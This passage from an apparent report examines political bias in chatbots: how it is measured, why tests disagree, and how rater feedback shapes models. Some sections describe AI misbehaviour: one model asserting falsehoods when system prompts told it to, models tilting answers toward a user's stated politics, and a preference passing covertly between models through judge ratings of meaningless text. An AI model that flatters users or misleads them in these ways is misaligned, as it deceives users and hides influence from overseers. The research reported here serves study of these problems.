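3. Gemini places that answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A score of 3, midway between the anchors, earns the most.
4. The reward for balance is multiplied by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced answer that says nothing useful earns little or nothing.
5. On a separate set of prompts, the model earns rewards only for being directly helpful.

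The researchers applied this to Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, with about 500 prompts of each kind. They used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the final scores. The last column below gives results on Anthropic's even-handedness test.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
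| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The training clearly worked by these measures, and the effect carried over to Anthropic's prompts, which are worded quite differently. Qwen's choices between policy proposals also moved toward the center. In a test of how models trade off outcomes for different groups, Qwen came closer to valuing lives equally across race, religion and political orientation. Instructions were less effective than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's system prompt on even-handedness, the answers became more balanced but less helpful, and the average of the two scores barely changed.

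The table also shows that the results depend heavily on how bias is defined. GPT-5.5 looks nearly neutral in the last column but quite slanted in the first, and two Grok models are at opposite ends of the range for commercial models. Independent tests of chatbots' politics have produced conflicting results for similar reasons.

Consistency training doesn't need people to label answers as left or right, so it can avoid the politics of individual raters, at least at this stage. The value judgement lies in the anchors instead. If Gemini writes a mild left-wing answer and an extreme right-wing one, the midpoint between them will be on the right, and the model will be trained to treat it as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked anchors from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they did not test anchors written by people. They also accept that the midpoint on an issue may not be the majority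 view. Developers could instead aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who study a question and recommend a policy.

### Balanced answers can be inaccurate

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for an essay arguing that human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950, and another asks for one arguing that natural changes have. The chatbot gives each user three confident paragraphs, with four studies cited in total and no caveats. The pair should do well on Anthropic's main measure, because the essays match in depth, engagement and apparent strength of evidence.

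The evidence overwhelmingly supports the first essay. The second can look equally strong only if the chatbot exaggerates weak studies, omits better ones or makes some up. A more accurate chatbot would warn only the second user that most of the evidence points the other way. But Phan and colleagues' judge looks for one-sided caveats, among other things, so greater accuracy could lower the score.

Anthropic tells Claude to stay accurate on every topic, and Phan and colleagues intend their training to leave consensus positions alone. But their symmetry scores don't measure factual accuracy, so it needs its own test. A model can become more symmetrical and less accurate. Mythos 5.1 improved on even-handedness, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because, when the likely harm was low, it more often followed instructions in system prompts to assert something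 false.

The federal rules have the same problem. The Department of Energy's clause allows the second essay because the user asked for a particular perspective. But if a user asks what caused most of the warming, the truth-seeking part of the clause requires a plain answer, while the neutrality part, read literally, forbids that answer because it puts a viewpoint at a disadvantage.

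## How far chatbots lean, and why the tests disagree

To enforce a neutrality rule, an agency needs a way to tell whether a model leans. In the companies' own tests, their latest models tend to score close to even-handed. Outside researchers have mostly found a lean to the left, but their estimates of its size range from large to barely detectable. In 2026 two tests of OpenAI's models produced nearly opposite results.

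Much of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Researchers use four main kinds:

| Kind of test | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice questionnaire | The model has to agree or disagree with fixed statements | How models compare under identical conditions | Users rarely ask such questions, and small changes in wording move the score |
| Voting-advice questions | Researchers compare the model's answers on current proposals with parties' positions | Which parties in one country the model is closest to | Minor issues usually count as much as major ones |
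| Open writing tasks | The model writes essays, posts or speeches, and a judge classifies them | What a user would receive | The judge, often another model, needs a definition of slant |
| Users' judgements | People read answers and decide which way they lean | Whether the public sees a slant | An accurate answer can look slanted |

### The Political Compass

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, the online test that Agiza and colleagues gave their *PoliTune* models. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Economic scores run from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and social scores from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Early studies usually placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left.

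The main critique of this method comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, and in 10 of them the researchers had pressed the model to pick one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues left out that demand, four of their ten models never picked an answer, and even the one that picked most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. They read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an answer and found that 63 argued both sides and 22 argued for one side. The answer such a model gives when forced to choose may differ from what it tells a user who simply asks.

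Some models still declined to choose an answer under extreme pressure. GPT-4 almost never picked one, even when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements but stayed on the libertarian left every time. The critique therefore weakens claims about how far left a model is more than it weakens the claim that the model lands on the left when forced to choose.

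Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to build a better measure. They object that the Political Compass has little documentation and includes irrelevant statements, such as one about whether astrology explains many things. They added questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, for a total of 89 statements. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase of each statement and a version with the opposite political meaning. The researchers put all three versions to 11 models in ten ways, three times each, for a total of 88,110 responses.

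Their score works as follows:

1. For left-wing statements, take the share of answers that agree and subtract the share that disagree.
2. Do the same for right-wing statements.
3. Subtract the left-wing figure from the right-wing one and divide by two.

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with both a left-wing statement and its right-wing opposite scores zero, so a habit of agreeing with everything is no longer mistaken for an ideology. By this measure, models tuned to follow instructions still leaned left, but the Political Compass had exaggerated the lean of some, including GPT-3.5. The scores also varied considerably with the prompt.

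In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues examined how the Political Compass turns answers into coordinates. The website keeps its formula secret, so they submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked backward from the results. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Switching between the extreme answers to an economic statement moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social statement moves the social score by 0.47. Changing a few answers can therefore noticeably shift a model's economic position.

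They then gave the test to eight openly available models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They used 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details. Most models landed on the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected where they landed.

Debevc and colleagues also explain why a score near the center may mean very little. A model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, averages zero on both scales when researchers shuffle the options. The smallest models scored near zero, perhaps only because the meaning of the statements had little effect on their answers.

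A single score can hide other inconsistencies. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) combined questionnaires with a task in which models labelled news articles by political slant. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas we would expect a left-wing reader to mistake them for right-leaning.

Questionnaires are more useful for tracking changes, because a flaw in the questions affects every round of testing in much the same way. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes how researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and concluded that only Grok had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted.

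### Matching chatbots to parties

In countries with several parties, many voters use websites that ask about current proposals and calculate which party they agree with most. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek 38 statements from one of these sites, Germany's popular Wahl-O-Mat, for the 2025 federal election. The proposals are up to date and the parties have official positions on them, which makes the results easier to interpret than a point on a political compass. But a chatbot that agrees with a party on ten minor questions and rejects its immigration policy can still come out as a close match.

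A more direct method is to ask the chatbot whom to vote for. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tended to favor certain parties, and the researchers advised Danes not to use the chatbots for voting advice. Convovo used this method on American races in October 2026 and found very strong preferences for Democrats in OpenAI's model and for Republicans in Grok. Because the question leaves no room for a balanced answer, a slight preference can produce a lopsided result.

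### What readers see

In *Measuring Perceived Slant*, a 2025 study, raters rather than researchers decide what counts as left or right. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements about the answers' slant.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived a milder one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by xAI's. OpenAI's seemed about four times as slanted as Google's, which seemed the least slanted. When the researchers averaged the judgements, Google's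 and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The most persuasive part of the study is that Democrats also saw a slant, since they have little reason to complain about a bias in their own favor. If only Republicans had seen one, we might suspect them of distrusting technology companies in general.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree. Across the study, telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, and Republicans said they were modestly more interested in using them.

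The researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reported in *AI's Political Architecture* that people saw every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Grok now seeming the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models.

Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. This is some evidence against a large market for chatbots with declared politics. But people were rating single answers from unnamed models, and they might still prefer an everyday assistant that shares their outlook.

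Readers can also mistake an accurate statement for a slanted one. Westwood, Hall and Grimmer reduced this problem by mostly choosing questions that depend on values rather than facts. Their study therefore doesn't show how people would judge answers about climate change or vaccines. Hall told Harrison that facts or principles may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions of slant.

The study also casts doubt on tests that use a model as the judge. Hall writes that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and he criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for having their own models grade their chatbots. Independent researchers also use model judges, because paying people to read 100,000 essays would cost too much.

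### The Washington Post and Chalmers

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, for example. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

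*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied a different set of six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, combined 97 proposals from Swedish voting guides and 10 statements of its own with 77 writing tasks based on real users' requests, such as an opinion piece, a press release or a social media caption. They worded each request in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, which produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as supporting the proposal, opposing it, balanced or a refusal.

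*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology's October press release, presented Grok as the exception. OpenAI's model was the most balanced in the Chalmers test but the most one-sided in the Post's. The table compares the five companies that appear in both tests. For Chalmers, it counts the issues on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral or ambivalent in response to neutrally worded requests.

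| Company | Model in the Post's test | Only left-leaning arguments | Model in the Chalmers test | Mostly balanced issues, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 80% | GPT Chat Latest | 77 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 70% | V4 Pro | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 40% | Grok 4.3 | 9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 |

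The two tests agree fairly well except on OpenAI. In both, Gemini was the most balanced of the other four. Leaving out Musk's Grok, Claude came next and DeepSeek was more one-sided. The Post's figures are less precise than they look, because the test had only 30 questions and the gap between Claude and Grok was a single answer.

The different model versions may explain some of OpenAI's reversal. "GPT Chat Latest" refers to whichever chat model OpenAI currently offers under that name, and the Swedish test used a version from May 2026. But versions can't fully explain why the tests disagree, because both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

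The task probably matters more. The Post told models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, describes an attempt to repeat the test with and without these instructions. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
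| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeat without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Repeat without any of the added instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

In 30 words, a model can barely state one argument. The Chalmers team allowed about 1,000 tokens, enough for several paragraphs. This difference in length could explain much of the gap between OpenAI's two results, though a model that drops the conservative argument first when space is short still leans in some way.

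For the last row, the replication kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This excludes questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view, such as the Post's question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most conservatives would also say no, so counting that answer as left-leaning inflates the result.

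A commenter on the essay pointed out a flaw in both versions of the test: a model could mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The essay reports a second round of scoring that checked for this, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as judges. About 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. The judges also rated each answer's overall position, and placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of center but only 11% solidly left. So GPT-5.5 usually presented conservative arguments when it had room, but more often than not sided mildly with the left.

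### Why the Swedish results look moderate

The Chalmers scores don't measure left and right directly. Each text gets a score from +2 if it only supports the proposal to −2 if it only opposes it, and the average is the model's position on that issue. Consider the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position is:

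(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83 on expanding legal gender recognition, so Grok was clearly more conservative on this issue. On a proposal to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92, but the other five also supported repeal, at +0.79. The five therefore wrote in favor of both expansion and repeal, a combination that no ordinary political outlook explains.

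A more likely explanation is that the models followed the wording of the requests. In Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request, the user asks for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, wording that already favors one answer. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when the request was worded this way. The researchers acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals may have caused this. The differences between models are more informative than the scores, because every model received the same requests.

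Grok differed from the other models on migration and crime as well as gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the others averaged about zero. It was also more supportive of banning burqas in public and of life sentences for teenagers. The Post likewise found that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, although its answers overall were more often left-leaning. Two very different tests therefore gave similar results for Grok 4.3 on one of the issues Musk cares most about. The Chalmers team sent each request separately through a developer service, so the instructions in the public Grok app probably did not cause the differences it found.

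The researchers compared the six models with Sweden's eight parties by calculating the average distance between each model's positions and each party's on 97 proposals. Every model was closest to the center-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

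This measure has trouble detecting a lean in a cautious model. The voting guides record whether each party agrees or disagrees, fully or partly, scored as 2, 1, −1 or −2. A model that wrote a balanced text every time would score 0 on everything and be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The distances in the study, from 1.45 to 1.92, all fall within that range. A party that often answered "partly agree" would also look closer to such a model than a party with firmer views, even though the model favors neither.

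How far left a chatbot appears also depends on the country. Universal public healthcare is a left-wing position in the United States, but conservative parties in much of Europe accept it. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in an American study with a similar design, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. They suggest that Swedish politics is further left than American politics, so the same answers look more moderate in Sweden. Their study can't confirm this because the American one tested different issues, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the Swedish result as evidence that chatbots are neutral by American standards.

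### Answers change with the user's politics

The Chalmers team tested each request without any earlier conversation. Real users often reveal their politics, by stating them or through their choice of words, and chatbots with memory can use that information in later answers.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether a user's stated politics change a model's measured lean. They gave six models questions from the Political Compass and from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and checked whether the survey answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. Then they repeated the questions with one added sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

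| What the user says | Partisan questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The ranges cover all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default, but they were closer to Republicans on most of these questions once the user claimed to be a Republican. By the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

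Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were already adapting their answers to an assumed questioner before the user gave any identity. When they asked the models to describe the person behind a typical survey question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. If models do adapt in this way, a questionnaire partly measures the answers they predict the questioner wants.

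This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A model's account of what a user wants may not describe what produced its answer. The researchers also point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right. But they calculated each shift from the same starting score that measured the lean, so the two could be correlated for that reason alone, and six models are too few to settle the matter. In any case, many users never mention their politics, so they get the default answer.

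Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues found a similar effect in ten models in *Framing the Narrative* (September 2026). They asked the models about ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using 2,700 invented user profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. In every model with enough data to tell, answers moved left when the user was described as liberal and right when the user was described as conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than any other trait.

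Users didn't have to state their politics to get different answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed commercial models. Building an assumption into the question, for example that immigration strains public services, had a larger average effect than changing the terms, though some of this may come from models agreeing with the assumption.

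Adapting to the user doesn't remove a model's lean altogether. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* summarizes a Financial Times analysis of how conversations with chatbots steer people. Grok pushed people toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed them toward the center-left, even after the analysis accounted for chatbots' tendency to agree with users. A chatbot that pushes people toward the center-left can move a far-left user to the right and a conservative user to the left.

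### What holds across the tests

The best-supported finding is that most major chatbots lean left by default on American political questions. Questionnaires, writing tasks and surveys of readers all support it. These methods have different weaknesses, so a shared flaw is unlikely to explain why they agree. The evidence is weaker for other countries, where the same answer may count as centrist or even right-wing.

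The measured size of a chatbot's lean varies with the test. GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers in 16% to 80% of cases, depending on the instructions and the choice of questions, so a claim that a chatbot is "80% left-wing" means little without the prompt and the scoring rule. Rankings of companies are only slightly more consistent. Gemini ranked among the more balanced models in both the American reader surveys and the two 2026 tests, but the Financial Times still found that it nudged users to the left.

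Grok's results show how quickly a finding can go out of date. Americans rated it the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025, but a year later it was the most conservative of the six models tested in Sweden on several issues. The two studies used different methods and different versions of Grok, so they can't show how much of the change came from xAI.

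## What happens when the raters' politics change

Most major chatbots lean left by default on American political questions, but that doesn't show whether their raters are responsible. A direct test is to start with identical models, change only who rates their answers, and compare the models' politics after training. Researchers have tried this on openly available models, with simulated raters in one study and real people in another.

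### Two copies with different raters

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues made two copies of the same model for each run of their experiment. One copy learned from simulated raters who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from simulated raters with the opposite mix. These raters represent a chatbot's users, but the training would work the same way with hired raters.

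The simulated raters' opinions came from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center survey questions that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. The researchers picked the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most. The procedure then ran as follows:

1. The starting model wrote eight answers to each question, each choosing one of the survey's options.
2. The researchers drew 50 simulated raters per question for each copy, in the 90 to 10 proportions.
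3. Each rater preferred the answer most popular in their own party and rejected the least popular one.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained each copy on its own raters' choices.

The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions, also chosen for large differences between the parties. The table shows how often the copies picked different answers, with the main results averaged over five runs. The lighter tuning went through the data once instead of twice and made smaller adjustments.

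| Model | Different answers, main experiment | Different answers, lighter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

To check whether the differences were political, the researchers scored each answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. An answer chosen by 60% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans would score 0.25. In all five runs for every model, the copy with mostly Democratic raters had the higher average score. If the direction were random, a given model would do this in all five runs only one time in 32.

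The political gap between the copies was smaller than one might expect from the number of answers that differed. The researchers' estimates of how strongly the models responded imply an average gap of roughly 0.02 to 0.045 in the main experiment. Some answers moved in the unexpected direction, and others presumably moved between options that were about equally popular with both parties.

The difference between the two columns matters at least as much as the highest figure, because the same partisan raters had a large effect on Qwen under one setting and very little under the other. Knowing a company's raters would therefore not be enough to predict its chatbot's politics. The starting model also matters, as the formula for a tuned model implies. If a model chose the same option in all eight answers to a question, the raters had nothing to choose between, so that question did not contribute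 to the training.

### Topics the raters never saw

Critics argue that tuning spreads raters' politics to topics that nobody rated. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by removing one broad subject at a time from the training questions and asking the models only about that subject. The subjects were foreign policy; government and media; economic policy and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration.

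The two Qwen copies still gave different answers to 39.8% of questions on subjects left out of the ratings, or 33.7% with differently worded instructions. They kept about two thirds of their political gap with one version of the instructions and more than four fifths with the other. So Qwen could give more Republican answers about immigration after its raters had judged only answers on other political subjects.

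The other models were less predictable. Mistral's answers shifted reliably in the expected direction mainly on economics and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies gave different answers from each other, but the direction of the difference depended on the subject and wording. The results on foreign policy are especially uncertain because only eight test questions covered it.

This is better evidence of spreading than the earlier *PoliTune* experiment, which trained models on deliberately partisan answers without holding back whole subjects from training. But the newer experiment's training questions were all survey questions with a large partisan gap, unlike most of the prompts InstructGPT's raters judged.

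### What happens when the feedback is mixed

A commercial chatbot's raters are unlikely to be 90% from one party, although nobody outside the companies knows the figure. To test the effect of a more politically mixed group of raters, Törnberg and colleagues used an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

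| Feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The political gap also fell, from 0.057 to 0.009. Mixing made the copies more alike but not necessarily neutral, since both could still share a lean from the starting model or the surveyed population.

The main experiment had no pairs of copies trained separately on the same mix of raters, so we can't tell how many of the different answers arose by chance. The last row also helps with this problem. At 100%, both copies learned from random samples of the same population, yet they differed on 3.8% of questions. This figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from one run of a different model, but it is about as large as the differences under lighter tuning, which could therefore be mostly due to chance.

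Another part of the experiment increased the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 20 to 50 without changing their political makeup. The copies differed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of questions respectively, which suggests that repeated partisan feedback adds up. But the mixing experiment also used 20 raters per question, and without any mixing its copies differed on 31.9% of questions rather than 26.9%. The two runs differed only in their random starting point, so chance can apparently shift the result by five points. That is nearly as much as the six-point rise from 20 to 50 raters, though far less than the drop from mixing.

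### Customers as raters

A chatbot could end up with partisan raters even if its maker never hired any. If Republicans prefer one chatbot and Democrats another, and each company trains on its own users' feedback, the chatbots could move further apart politically. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

Their evidence that people sort themselves this way comes from a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

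The researchers then simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In each round, users tended to choose a chatbot near their own position, and each chatbot then moved:

new position = old position + η × (audience's average − old position) − λ × old position

η (eta) is how strongly a chatbot learns from its audience, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the company pulls it back toward neutral. In the main simulation, η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01. With a fixed audience, a chatbot would settle at η / (η + λ), or five sixths, of its audience's average position. But the audience changes too, because a chatbot that moves right attracts more right-wing users, whose feedback moves it further right.

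Small starting differences between the chatbots grew large, and the chatbots mostly kept their original order from left to right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the chatbots, the separation largely disappeared, even though users chose as before. The separation also shrank when every chatbot received the same pooled feedback.

The simulation shows that a spiral is possible under certain assumptions. The main version set users' sensitivity to political fit near the top of the range the researchers derived from the human data. With less sensitive users or a stronger pull toward neutral, the differences sometimes didn't grow. The researchers also haven't shown that people notice the differences that tuning produced in their models, or choose between models because of them.

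A company might keep Democrats and Republicans on the same chatbot by adapting it to each user, but the two groups would then hear different things from it. In a small additional test, Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on balanced feedback that stated whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then gave the two kinds of user different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on 3% to 4%.

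### How real people rated the answers

The simulated raters always rewarded the answer most popular in their party. Real raters have instructions and may mark an answer as helpful even if they disagree with it. The experiments by Törnberg and colleagues therefore show what a model can learn from political ratings, but not whether real ratings are political.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person judged five answers on five qualities: toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, and emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the user's feelings).

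All the prompts were about gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. If raters' politics affect what they consider harmful, we might expect to see it in their ratings of these answers.

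But political orientation did not predict ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives did rate tone more generously than liberals. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 27% higher for emotional awareness and 28% higher for sensitivity. For example, if a liberal had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, an otherwise similar conservative would have about a 56% chance.

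This is limited evidence against the idea that liberal raters mark far more answers as toxic. Only 19% of the participants were conservative, so the study could have missed a small effect, and it combined American and German conservatives, who disagree on many issues. The prompts also didn't cover subjects such as taxes, immigration or guns. Even so, raters within each group often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

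Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune two versions of each of seven open models, one on liberal ratings and the other on an equal number of conservative ratings. The versions tuned on liberal ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness, or about five points out of 100. This may be because liberals were harder to satisfy, so their ratings set a stricter standard. Toxicity did not differ significantly between the two versions. The study did not measure the models' political opinions, so it shows that the raters' politics affected the models' tone, but does not show that they gave the models an ideology.

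### How a company combines disagreeing ratings

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect than who the raters were. Ali and colleagues combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways and tuned models on the results. The table shows how much each method changed a model's toxicity score compared with no tuning. A more negative number means less toxic answers.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
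|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's mark | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than taking a majority vote did. By comparison, models tuned on women's and men's ratings differed by 0.035. A five-point rating scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no scale.

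Some of this may reflect the amount of data, since people disagreed about 85% of the answers and keeping only unanimous ratings discards those answers. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, although both leave at most one rating per answer. Majority voting discards how strongly people felt and what the minority thought.

Critics of raters rarely discuss this choice, which the company's engineers make. Two companies could hire the same people, give them the same guidelines and still produce chatbots that apply different standards for what is offensive.

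### Ratings with no political content

The argument that raters give chatbots a political ideology would be much stronger if raters' politics could pass into a model through their ratings of nonpolitical text, such as recipes and emails. Two small experiments are relevant, though neither used human raters.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acting as a judge could pass on a preference by rating meaningless text. They had one model continue lists of numbers and instructed a second model, the judge, to love a particular animal, such as cats. For each prompt, they labeled the list whose probability rose most under that instruction as preferred and the list whose probability rose least as rejected.

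After training on these choices, the first model became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, even though no list mentioned an animal. When the researchers reversed the choices, its preference for cats fell. The effect also appeared for lions but was weaker for pandas. A second round of training strengthened the effect in some cases.

This result doesn't show that a progressive contractor can make a chatbot progressive by rating its arithmetic. The judge and the student were copies of the same model, and earlier research had found that this kind of transfer is stronger between matching models. The method also relied on tiny differences in probability that a human rater can't see. The result is more worrying for companies that use one model to rate another's answers, because a preference could pass between the models without appearing in any text a person might check.

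Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained models on example answers instead of ratings. Terry used just under 100 examples to train one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favorites, and just under 100 to train another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

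Both copies' political answers changed in similar ways. Each became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The examples may simply have taught the models to state opinions, which the original usually avoided. The training also made them less coherent. When Terry asked the coastal copy why it had given abortion the highest score, one reply began, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

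So training on non-political material can change a model's political answers without moving them toward the politics associated with that material. To test more directly whether raters' politics shape a chatbot's, researchers could tune one copy of a model on Democrats' ratings of everyday conversations and another on Republicans' ratings, then compare the two copies' political answers.

### Inconsistent raters

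Some raters may influence what a model treats as harmful without having a consistent view of harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a person who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and scored one 100 for harm and the other 0, though they meant much the same thing.

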